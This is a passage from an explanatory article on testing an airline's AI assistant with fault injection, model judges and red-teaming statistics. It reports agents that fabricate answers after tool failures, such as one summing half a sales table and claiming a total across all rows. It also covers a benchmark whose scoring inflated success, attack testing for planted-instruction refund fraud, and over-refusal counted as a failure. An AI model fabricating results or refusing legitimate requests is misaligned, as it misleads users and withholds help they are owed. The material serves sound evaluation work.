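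Gupta's other results favour ReAct by similarly small margins. With Gemini, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs on the original requests and Reflexion in 77. On the most heavily altered requests, the counts were 72 and 69. ReAct, the simpler design, may well be better, but a convincing test of a gap this size would need about 160 faults for each design.

### How many runs the airline needs

The airline has a success rate of 95% without faults and wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, or power, of detecting the fall if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the number of runs in each group:

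*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 137

The airline needs about 140 runs with the fault and 140 without it to detect a fall of ten points. Detecting a fall of five points would take about 430 runs in each group.

These numbers hold only if every run in the fault group encounters the fault. If each tool call has a 20% chance of failing, a task with one call hits a fault 20% of the time and a task with five calls 67% of the time. If only 40% of runs encounter a fault that lowers their success rate by ten points, the overall rate falls by four points, and the airline would need about 640 runs in each group. The airline would do better to make the first booking lookup fail in every run of the fault group.

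Running the same tasks in both groups can reduce the total. If both runs of a task succeed or both fail, the pair does not favour either group. The evidence comes from pairs with different outcomes, and the fewer of these there are for a given fall in success, the fewer pairs the airline needs:

| Only the run with the fault fails | Only the control run fails | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14.25% of pairs | 4.25% | 143 |
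| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 11% | 1% | 92 |
| 10% | 0% | 76 |

In every row, the fault lowers success by ten percentage points. In the first row, the two runs of a task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, so pairing saves nothing. In the third row, pairing saves about a third of the runs. The airline can estimate which row applies from a pilot of perhaps 30 pairs, though a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate.

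The table gives the number of different tasks, not runs. Running 28 tasks five times each also gives 140 runs, but if the fault is harmless in one run of a task, it will probably be harmless in the others. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by calculating margins of error with the task, not the run, as the unit. Repeats are more useful for measuring how often a fault disrupts a particular task. The hardware-fault experiments used 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 control runs and 15 to 25 runs with faults per task.

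The airline can also make the two runs in a pair more alike. Woo and colleagues compared models' responses to an error from the same point in the conversation. Similarly, the airline's testers can save a conversation and its databases just before the booking lookup and continue from there twice, once with the fault and once without. Any misunderstanding earlier in the conversation will then affect both runs.

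## What fault injection finds and what it misses

The airline's engineers might predict that a failed booking lookup will lower the assistant's success rate by less than ten percentage points. In published experiments, many agents' success rates fell by far more. Agents usually handled visible faults, such as an error message, better than faults that produced a plausible but wrong result. Measures of uptime and response time don't detect these hidden faults either, so the most damaging faults may be the least likely to trigger an alarm.

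### Agents that finish with worse answers

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that alters what passes between an agent and its tools. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they collected 57,240 threads in which developers of public tools discussed problems and changes. A language model sorted the threads, and about a quarter described a failure. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit error messages, 19% are wrong or malformed results that arrive without a warning, and 10% are delays or missing replies.

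The researchers set 25 tasks, such as converting units or finding places on a map. They ran each task three times with each combination of two models and three agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's loop), which made 450 runs. They did these 450 runs once without the injector, once with the injector changing nothing, and once with it injecting faults, for a total of 1,350. Another language model scored the answers.

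Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet 93% of runs with faults still finished, compared with 98% of control runs. Among tasks that finished both with and without faults, the average score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53. A monitor that counted only finished tasks would have shown a five-percentage-point drop in completion and missed most of the damage.

In two of the frameworks, a run ends when the model writes a reply without requesting another tool, so it ends the same way whether the model found the answer or stopped without one because a tool was broken. At the airline, a conversation could close normally even though the assistant never managed to open the booking.

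The scores penalise some good behaviour. When the map search failed, one agent told the user that it couldn't use the search and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero. The airline should count honest admissions separately from wrong answers, because it would want this kind of reply from its assistant.

In one respect, the average understates the damage, because it includes runs that no fault reached. There were 55 of these among the 450 runs in the fault group, mostly because the agent called no tool or the scheduled fault never fired. In the remaining runs, the score fell from 8.15 to 2.72. Further faults in the same run made little difference, because most runs had a permanent fault at the first tool call, and one such fault was enough to spoil the task.

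The damage also depended on whether the model could do the task without the tool. Scores fell by 19% for unit conversion and by 97% for a task that needed live data on computer games. The airline's assistant may be able to give a general rule about cabin bags without looking it up, but it needs the booking system to find a customer's booking.

### Why the larger model did no better

This experiment compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. They scored about equally without faults. With faults, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score and finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, although the answers it did finish scored slightly higher.

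Any extra knowledge a larger model may have can't replace live data that a tool fails to return, so the model needs to diagnose the fault well. Iannillo and colleagues examined the larger model's reasoning in one framework and found no case in which it correctly distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. It often guessed that it had formatted the request wrongly, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, wrote longer outputs and kept retrying for slightly longer, which may explain why it ran out of time more often.

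The experiment leaves open whether model size matters. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of the score retained runs from 39 percentage points in the smaller model's favour to 37 in the larger one's, so either could have a substantial advantage.

The framework may matter more than the model. After a failure, one framework's agents tried a different tool 68% of the time, while agents in the other two more often stopped and wrote an answer. LangChain retained the largest share of its score, but its agents also encountered fewer faults because they made far fewer tool calls than the agents that kept switching tools. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which injected 15 types of fault into groups of agents, likewise found that stronger models were not consistently more robust and that how the agents were arranged mattered as much as the model's strength.

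### Faults in the model's own replies

An agent also depends on its connection to the model, especially if the company rents the model from a supplier. AgentChaos injects faults into that connection. It can return a server error, delay a reply, empty it, cut it short, garble it or change its format. Each of these six faults can affect the model's text or its tool calls and can follow one of four patterns over time, which gives 48 settings. Another 17 settings combine faults or vary their position, for a total of 65.

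AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports how much these faults reduced the share of programming problems that agents solved on the first attempt. The table gives the average loss in percentage points on HumanEval, a standard set of such problems.

| Agent design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, in which each agent passes its work to the next | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
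| Debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| Conversation between agents | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| Agents that divide the work and revise it repeatedly | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The pipeline loses most with all four models, by a wide margin, but the order of the other three designs changes from model to model. The figures therefore only partly support the developers' conclusion that the designs rank in the same order with every model. The design matters less when the fault affects every call to the model, because even the sturdier designs then collapse.

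A single agent with tools, the design closest to the airline's assistant, lost only 0.87 points, but it worked on different and much longer programming tasks, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table. An agent that solves few tasks without injected faults also has few successes to lose. According to IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the project's code repository, the researchers rebuilt all five systems on one framework. That makes the comparison between designs fairer, but the original products may handle errors differently.

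Truncated replies caused the largest losses. When AgentChaos cut a reply to 30% of its length, the next agent often accepted the fragment as a complete answer. Agents noticed more dramatic faults, such as server errors and timeouts, and tried again. Attempts to diagnose truncation from the agent's behaviour were right only 4.3% of the time, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead.

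The airline can catch many of these cases with ordinary software. Model suppliers generally return a short code for why a reply ended, so the software can reject a reply that reached its length limit or arrived without the code. The airline can also test how well its engineers diagnose faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides logs from 275 runs, covering ten types of fault and fault-free controls, with every trace of the injector removed. The airline could make a similar set from its own experiments and ask the engineers on duty to find the fault.

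### Lost messages, repeated refunds and buried errors

When several agents share a task, how information passes between them can matter more than which model they use. Zhou and colleagues compared three layouts in more than 29,000 runs. In the sequential layout, a worker agent passes its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to a deciding agent. In the flat layout, the worker also sends the evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates the work and checks the result.

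With faults injected, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. Almost all of the flat layout's advantage came from faults in the handover of evidence, which its extra route bypassed. When the fault occurred earlier, the layouts' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. In matched comparisons, changing the model turned at most 4.5% of failed runs into successes, while switching to the flat layout did so for 19% to 27%.

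Agents could also recover from a missing tool result if they had a chance to check the data again. In one set of website administration tasks, the researchers removed a tool result partway through 110 runs. The agent succeeded in 74 of the 82 runs where it later obtained another table from the site, and failed in all 28 where it didn't.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records produced no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was readable. These failures would not always have given a user a wrong answer. In one case, the answer matched the expected one, but the run failed because three required pieces of evidence had not reached the verifier. If the airline uses a second agent to approve complicated refunds, that agent should read the booking record itself rather than rely entirely on the first agent's summary.

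Safeguards against repeated actions can slow a system down and leave actions unresolved. In Xu's experiments, the version that prevented duplicate actions after crashes and repeated requests handled about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record. When Xu made saving these records fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. An airline that pays a few refunds a minute could tolerate the lower speed, but it would need staff to settle the unresolved refunds.

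The wording and position of an error message can affect recovery only when a failure produces a message. Woo and colleagues found that five of six open models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. Presenting the error more clearly raised success on a benchmark of explicit errors. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark that mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data, but that benchmark has only 24 tasks, so a small gain could have gone undetected.

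### Do faults cause hallucination?

MCP-Injector gives little evidence that faults lead agents to produce plausible answers without using tools properly. Iannillo and colleagues counted runs in which the judge considered the answer reasonably good but saw almost no appropriate tool use. They found 27 among the 450 runs with faults, compared with 21 when the injector changed nothing and 16 without the injector. The runs with faults had six more cases than those where the injector changed nothing, but the two fault-free groups also differed by five. In 17 of the 27 runs, the agent had called no tool at all, so no fault could have caused the behaviour.

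These answers lacked support from the tools, but some may have been right. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A count of unsupported answers therefore doesn't show how often a fault makes an agent say something false.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested that more directly. They ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with known answers and injected nine types of fault into files, databases and other tools. Overall, 17.3% of the runs ended in fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The type of fault made a large difference:

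| Fault | Fabrication | Admitted failure or no result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data arrives | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The rate for partial data may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where that fault fired, the output contained nothing for it to degrade.

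Kaynar and colleagues also injected faults at the same point while varying only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, far more often than when it refused access. This is good evidence that the content of a fault affects how often agents fabricate. Fabrication rates also varied by agent, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

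Other experiments follow the same pattern. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a failure honestly when their input stated it, and fabricated mainly when they had to infer it. Adding one sentence that named the failure cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. *AgentCheck* (2026) ran ten tests of each fault on five agent configurations. The configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of ten when a tool failed to work, but fewer than five when it returned poor data.

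ChaosLLM, an earlier experiment by Iannillo with GPT-4, a smaller version of it and o3, showed the same pattern. Long delays caused no wrong answers in 45 runs, and badly garbled values caused seven. Slightly wrong values caused 24 according to the results table, or 26 according to the text.

Hidden faults cause false answers, but some of these answers accurately repeat what a tool returned. If the booking system gives the fare as $108 instead of $180 and the assistant repeats it, the airline has to correct the data or check it. If the assistant receives three of a customer's five bookings and says that she has only three, it may need better instructions as well as better data. Testers can use the tool log to distinguish these cases from figures the assistant invented.

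### Do the results apply to current models?

None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra or other models released in November 2026. The four models in the AgentChaos results date from late 2025. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, Woo and colleagues used open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and Xu replayed earlier outputs from GLM and DeepSeek models.

Results for visible faults probably understate how well current models handle them. GPT-6 Astra reported that a search tool was missing far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in some of OpenAI's tests.

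Using a better model helps less with silent faults, because the reply may contain no sign that anything is wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met several conditions. In some runs, the catalogue ignored one condition and returned a count that was too high, with a success code. Seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of the runs with such faults, and three more advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, did little better at 70.2%.

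Such faults are common outside the laboratory. Dip and colleagues tried plausible mistakes, such as a misspelt filter name, on 15 public research databases. Eleven returned at least one faulty result as if the request had succeeded, and one count was 691 times too large.

These results do not set a permanent limit, because a stronger model could send extra queries to check the count. Results also depend on whether a model will admit doubt. When Dip and colleagues warned the open models that a count had failed a check, 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. When they also told the models that they could answer "cannot be determined", the figure fell to 18.2%. A new model or a new sentence in the system prompt could therefore change the airline's results greatly, and the airline would have to repeat its experiments after either change.

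### Three bugs at Anthropic

Faults that quietly worsen answers also occur in the systems that run the models. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some users had been getting poor answers from Claude for several weeks.

From August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests. A user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it, so some people received repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

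The other two bugs came from changes made on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases, but its tests did not reveal the damage users were reporting. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and normal variation in the results hid small changes. The bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on its live systems, and a check for unexpected characters.

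A rough calculation shows how such a bug can go unnoticed. Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 test questions through its live service every day, and the model normally gets 50 wrong, give or take about seven. If 0.8% of the questions reach a faulty server that gets half of them wrong, the expected total rises to about 54, which is within the normal variation. If 16% reach it, the expected total rises to about 122, which should be easy to notice.

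A chaos experiment could reveal the small fault by sending all 1,000 questions to the wrong kind of server, which would make about 500 answers wrong. Engineers could also use the experiment to find out how large a fault must be for their daily test to detect it. But they would have to think of this fault first, and measure the quality of the answers as well as the speed of the servers.

### Objections to chaos engineering for AI

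Random faults do not imitate an attacker who picks the worst one. The airline's fault catalogue has 25 combinations, pairing five places with five kinds of fault. Suppose only one combination causes a double refund. A tester who picks a combination at random for each of 50 runs has a 13% chance of never trying it, while a fraudster who knows how to trigger that fault needs only one attempt. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their results would understate the damage an intelligent adversary could do.

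Testers can reduce this gap by choosing faults deliberately. Zhou and colleagues mention lineage-driven fault injection, an older method that targets the parts whose failure is most likely to prevent a successful outcome. For a refund, those include the fare check and the payment confirmation. Testers can also combine faults with attacks, for example by switching off the policy search and then repeating the refund fraud. They can then see whether the fraud works more often during an outage, which they couldn't learn from either test alone.

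Critics can also object that open-ended text has no simple steady state. Netflix can count how many videos start, but two good replies to a stranded passenger may share hardly a sentence. The answer is to measure the facts and actions that must stay the same, as in a metamorphic test. Dip and colleagues use a rule of this kind for counts:

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Among tomorrow's flights from Vancouver, those with free seats and those without must add up to the total. If there are 40 flights and the system ignores the condition about seats, the query for flights with seats and the query for flights without them both return 40. The results add up to 80 instead of 40, so the software can detect an error without having the right answer. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public services, 61 allowed an exact check of some kind.

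When Dip and colleagues had the surrounding software withhold any count that failed a check, wrong answers fell to 1.7% for the open models and 0.5% for the three GPT models, but the agents often gave no answer. Checks like this cannot show whether an explanation is clear or an apology is sincere, so people still have to read some of the replies.

Variation between runs makes small effects hard to prove. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this variation to "flaky" software tests, which can pass and then fail without any change to the program. Large effects are still detectable, such as the 4.85-point fall in task score in MCP-Injector (95% confidence interval 4.48 to 5.22). Smaller ones, such as the gap between agent designs in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, may not be. Woo and colleagues avoided the problem by using software that always gives the same output for the same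 input. This isolates the effect of an error message but leaves out the randomness that customers will encounter.

Testers may also blame the model for a fault that would make any software fail. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) gave a simulated robot arm the same physical faults under two controllers, the language model Llama-3 and a fixed script. Both succeeded in the same 33 of 60 trials. The model did worse only when the injector corrupted its written plan, a step that the script did not use. Joy tested just one task, but the comparison is worth copying. If a simple web form also fails whenever the booking system is down, the airline needs to make the booking system more reliable before it improves the model.

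The risk to users is the hardest objection to answer. Chaos engineers limit it by affecting few people and stopping the experiment when a measurement worsens. But while a viewer notices at once when a film fails to start, a customer who is given a false refund deadline may not find out for weeks, and an automatic stop can't protect her if no measurement detects the false answer. Iannillo and colleagues recommend their injector only for testing before release.

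Testing on a copy of the service avoids that harm but can miss faults that depend on live conditions. One of Anthropic's bugs came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. As a compromise, the airline could send copies of some real questions to a faulty version of the assistant, whose tools can read records but not change them, and discard its replies. Customers would still get answers from the normal service. The airline would have to pay for the extra model calls and protect customers' privacy, and it still could not learn how people react to a faulty answer.

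These objections are good reasons to run most experiments on a copy and to distrust small differences, but fault injection is still worth doing. The most harmful faults are often too rare to appear in a sample and can occur without an attacker, so without fault injection the airline might discover them only through complaints.

### Which method finds which failure

The airline needs all three approaches because each can miss failures that another finds easily. The table adds to the earlier comparison for hallucination. In the table, "attack testing" means both penetration testing and red-teaming.

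| Failure | Attack testing | Sampling real use | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction triggers a refund | Finds it and the route it took | Rarely meets it | Adds little, unless a fault disables a safeguard |
| Stranger reads another passenger's booking | Finds it by trying to get access | Rarely meets it | Finds it only if a fault mixes up records |
| Customer is steered towards a voucher | Finds examples with simulated customers | Finds it if people review whole conversations | Adds little |
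| Partial data leads to a false answer | Finds it if an attacker can remove data | Misses it if reviewers rely on the same data | Produces it with a known right answer |
| Lost confirmation leads to a second refund | Finds it if an attacker can interrupt the reply | Rarely meets it | Produces it safely with simulated payments |
| Supplier's servers quietly give worse answers | Usually misses it | Finds it if testing is continuous and the change is large | Shows whether monitoring would notice a similar fault |

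## Grading the results and working out what they prove

The airline now has thousands of transcripts, tool logs and database records, and somebody has to decide which runs failed. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, so it depends on the judge as well as the assistant. Even with a perfect judge, testers can conclude too much from a low rate or from no successful attacks if they have run too few trials.

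### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | Good at deciding | Likely mistakes | In the airline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final state | Whether money moved or a record changed | Misses harm that leaves no record, or that its author did not foresee | Finds a wrongful refund but not a false promise of one |
| Planted secret | Whether particular data leaked | Misses altered copies and every other kind of failure | Finds the invented passenger's passport number in a stranger's chat |
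| Person | Whether a reply misleads or pressures somebody | Applies standards unevenly, and is slow and expensive | Spots a customer being steered towards a voucher |
| Language model | Whether thousands of replies break a written rule | Is swayed by style, and misses failures that develop over several messages | Grades every reply overnight |

A planted secret, like the codes in the Nevan audit, gives the clearest proof but covers only one kind of failure. For refunds, the airline should start by having a program check the final state of the database for unwanted changes as well as the intended one. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) rejects a run that creates a duplicate ticket or pays an ineligible refund, even if the agent also did what the customer asked. In 30 cases where the database can't show whether the run succeeded, it adds a yes-or-no question about the agent's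 final reply.

The scoring program can also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a fault in the scoring of τ-bench, another set of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's scoring function worked out the right answer by carrying out the correct actions in the agent's own database, and it never undid them. The benchmark's own software had already recorded the agent's result, so that result was unaffected. But a separate program that scored each conversation afterwards read the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Across 4,320 conversations, the reported success rate was 94.3%, and the corrected rate was 65.5%. The correction also changed which agent ranked first. The airline can catch a fault like this by scoring a conversation in which the assistant did nothing and checking that it fails.

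Harm can be visible only in an agent's transcript or only in the files and records it leaves behind. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave one model judge the transcript and let another inspect the files and records. Of 127 real harms, both judges caught 66, the inspecting judge alone caught 33, the transcript judge alone caught ten, and both missed 18. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it caught 86% of the harms. A single judge with both kinds of evidence did no better than the two separate verdicts, partly because it inspected less. The inspecting judge also raised more false alarms, with 14 on 86 harmless runs compared with six for the transcript judge.

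The airline could grade clear cases with a program and the rest with a model. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps, and a human expert agreed with the model on 70 of the 76 unclear cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the planted text before it stopped.

### How model judges go wrong

Replacing the judge can change the result even when the attacks and replies stay the same. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared garak's default detectors, most of which look for fixed patterns, with a language model acting as the judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Reported success rates could move by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. For example, a keyword detector may count a refusal as a successful attack because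 the reply contains none of the expected phrases.

Model judges are particularly unreliable on text produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Accuracy over all replies would be higher, but the finding is still worrying because these are the replies counted in an attack success rate.

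A judge may also detect a problem without anybody hearing about it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a live assistant that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the automated check that could block a release flagged none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge noted a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about order confirmations and shopping baskets under tone, and the release check did not read those scores. The airline's judge needs a category for every failure the airline cares about, and somebody should trace one planted failure from the transcript to the final report.

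Judges also need the full record. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took cases that judges had decided correctly and showed the judges less of what the agent had done. When several steps appeared as one, or a second agent's work appeared only as a result, judges gave a wrong verdict or could not give one in about 31% of these cases. Restoring the missing steps fixed 85.5% of these failures. A judge that sees only "refund checked and approved" cannot tell whether the assistant looked at the fare rules.

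Evaluators usually check a model judge against human grades, but those grades need checking too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes the lack of standards for choosing graders and designing their work. The airline could have two employees who know the fare rules grade the same 100 conversations separately. If they often disagree, the written rule is probably too unclear for any judge to apply consistently.

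### Correcting the failure rate

If the airline knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it correctly leaves alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

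true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the airline's conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The true failure rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. In 1,000 conversations, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 31 | 3 | 34 |
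| No failure | 29 | 937 | 966 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Nearly half of the conversations the judge flags are acceptable. It wrongly flags only 3% of acceptable conversations, but these outnumber failures 28 to 1.

These error rates are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could be from about 91% to 99%. That range would make the correction almost useless for the airline, because the true failure rate would be 5.6% at a specificity of 99%, while at 94% false alarms alone would account for every flag.

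*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. With the error rates above, a flagged rate of zero gives an impossible true rate of −3.4%. A release check like the coffee brand's therefore can't be used to estimate how many defects it missed.

The airline can have people read all 60 flagged conversations to remove the false alarms. Finding the missed failures is harder because only about three of the 940 unflagged conversations contain one, so a random sample of 100 would have a 31% chance of including any. Measuring sensitivity on known failures, such as those from the fault-injection experiments, is more efficient, as long as they resemble the failures the judge will be used to detect.

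### Grading the request and the response

A reply may be harmful in one conversation and useful in another. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and other clients, handles this in cybersecurity. A program that looks for open connections on a network can help the network's owner close them or help an attacker get in. Most people who ask a model for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders.

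Scale's graders score the request before they read the response, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. A user given an explanation would have to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code would only have to find a target.

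The severity of a finding depends on both scores. For example, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if they named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker may split a job into requests that each look harmless.

In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts. A model judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, which has public weights, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. All the closed models stayed below 16%, and the two best below 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not measure how the models would respond to a task spread over a long conversation.

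A model that refused everything would score zero on this test and be useless to a defender. Scale therefore counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. Its testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing to explain an ordinary security tool protects nobody, because an attacker can turn to a more permissive model. That argument is weaker when the more permissive model would do the task noticeably worse.

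Other testers have started to count both kinds of error. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 1, 2026) introduced an index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. An airline should keep the two error rates separate, because a single score can hide a rise in one and a fall in the other. Paying a fraudster and turning away a customer who is owed $180 are both failures, but they need different fixes. The grader should decide from the booking and the fare rules whether the customer is owed a refund before reading the assistant's reply.

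### When attack success rates can be compared

If one supplier reports an attack success rate of 2% and another reports 20%, the second model may be less secure, or its testers may have tried harder. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set out two conditions for a fair comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each rate must validly measure the quantity it is meant to estimate.

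Testers often break the first condition by counting attempts differently. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so both figures accurately describe the same attack on the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues give a published example in which one method appeared to succeed 89% of the time and its rival 31%. For the first figure, a harmful request counted as a success if the best of 392 replies passed, while the second was based on a single reply.

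One experiment tested a simple alternative to sophisticated attacks by sending each harmful request unchanged and collecting 50 replies at a high temperature. With Llama 2 7B, an old model, at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, with about the same number of attempts but a different judge. Much of that method's success may have come from repeated attempts.

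As Claude Opus 4.5's results on the Gray Swan benchmark suggested, the rate for 100 attempts also depends on how success is spread across scenarios. Each row of this table has an average success rate of 1%:

| How success is spread across scenarios | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance per attempt | 63% of scenarios |
| One scenario in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 10% of scenarios |
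| One scenario in 100 always fails, the rest never do | 1% of scenarios |

The second condition concerns what the testers ask and how they grade the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found some that broke no reasonable policy, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category for political activities, only one prompt in ten was a clear violation, so a model that properly answered the others would look unsafe.

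The judge may also have different error rates on different systems. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge grades 80% of the replies from each correctly. On system A, it flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On system B, it flags 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The judge's errors cause the entire 14-point difference. Testers need to measure its sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and each kind of attack, because equal overall accuracy does not rule out this problem.

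False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, independently each time, 100 attempts against a perfectly safe system have a 95% chance of producing at least one "success". A person should therefore check any success that a program found by trying many times.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers run 300 independent trials of the refund fraud and see no failures. This suggests a true failure rate below 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. But at 1%, a million similar conversations would contain about 10,000 failures. The real number may be far smaller, or zero, but the test cannot show which.

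If a test finds no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%. This assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches 90% of them, the limit rises only to 1.1%, but if it catches 20%, the limit rises to 5%.

The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This difference is partly intentional, since most users are not attackers, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare with the test prompts. Still, 300 trials of one fraud without a failure are weak evidence of how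 the system will behave with ordinary customers, or with a fraudster who has a different idea.

### How far a clean result should change the airline's mind

A limit on the failure rate does not say how much more confident the airline should be. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two explanations. Suppose that a risky assistant fails at rate *p* and an acceptable one at half that rate. After *n* clean trials:

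likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely whether or not the assistant is risky, so it should change nobody's mind. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the assistant is risky to a tenth of what they were.

| Failure rate of a risky assistant | Ratio after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 458 |
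| 0.1% | 0.86 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.985 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.9985 | 460,514 |

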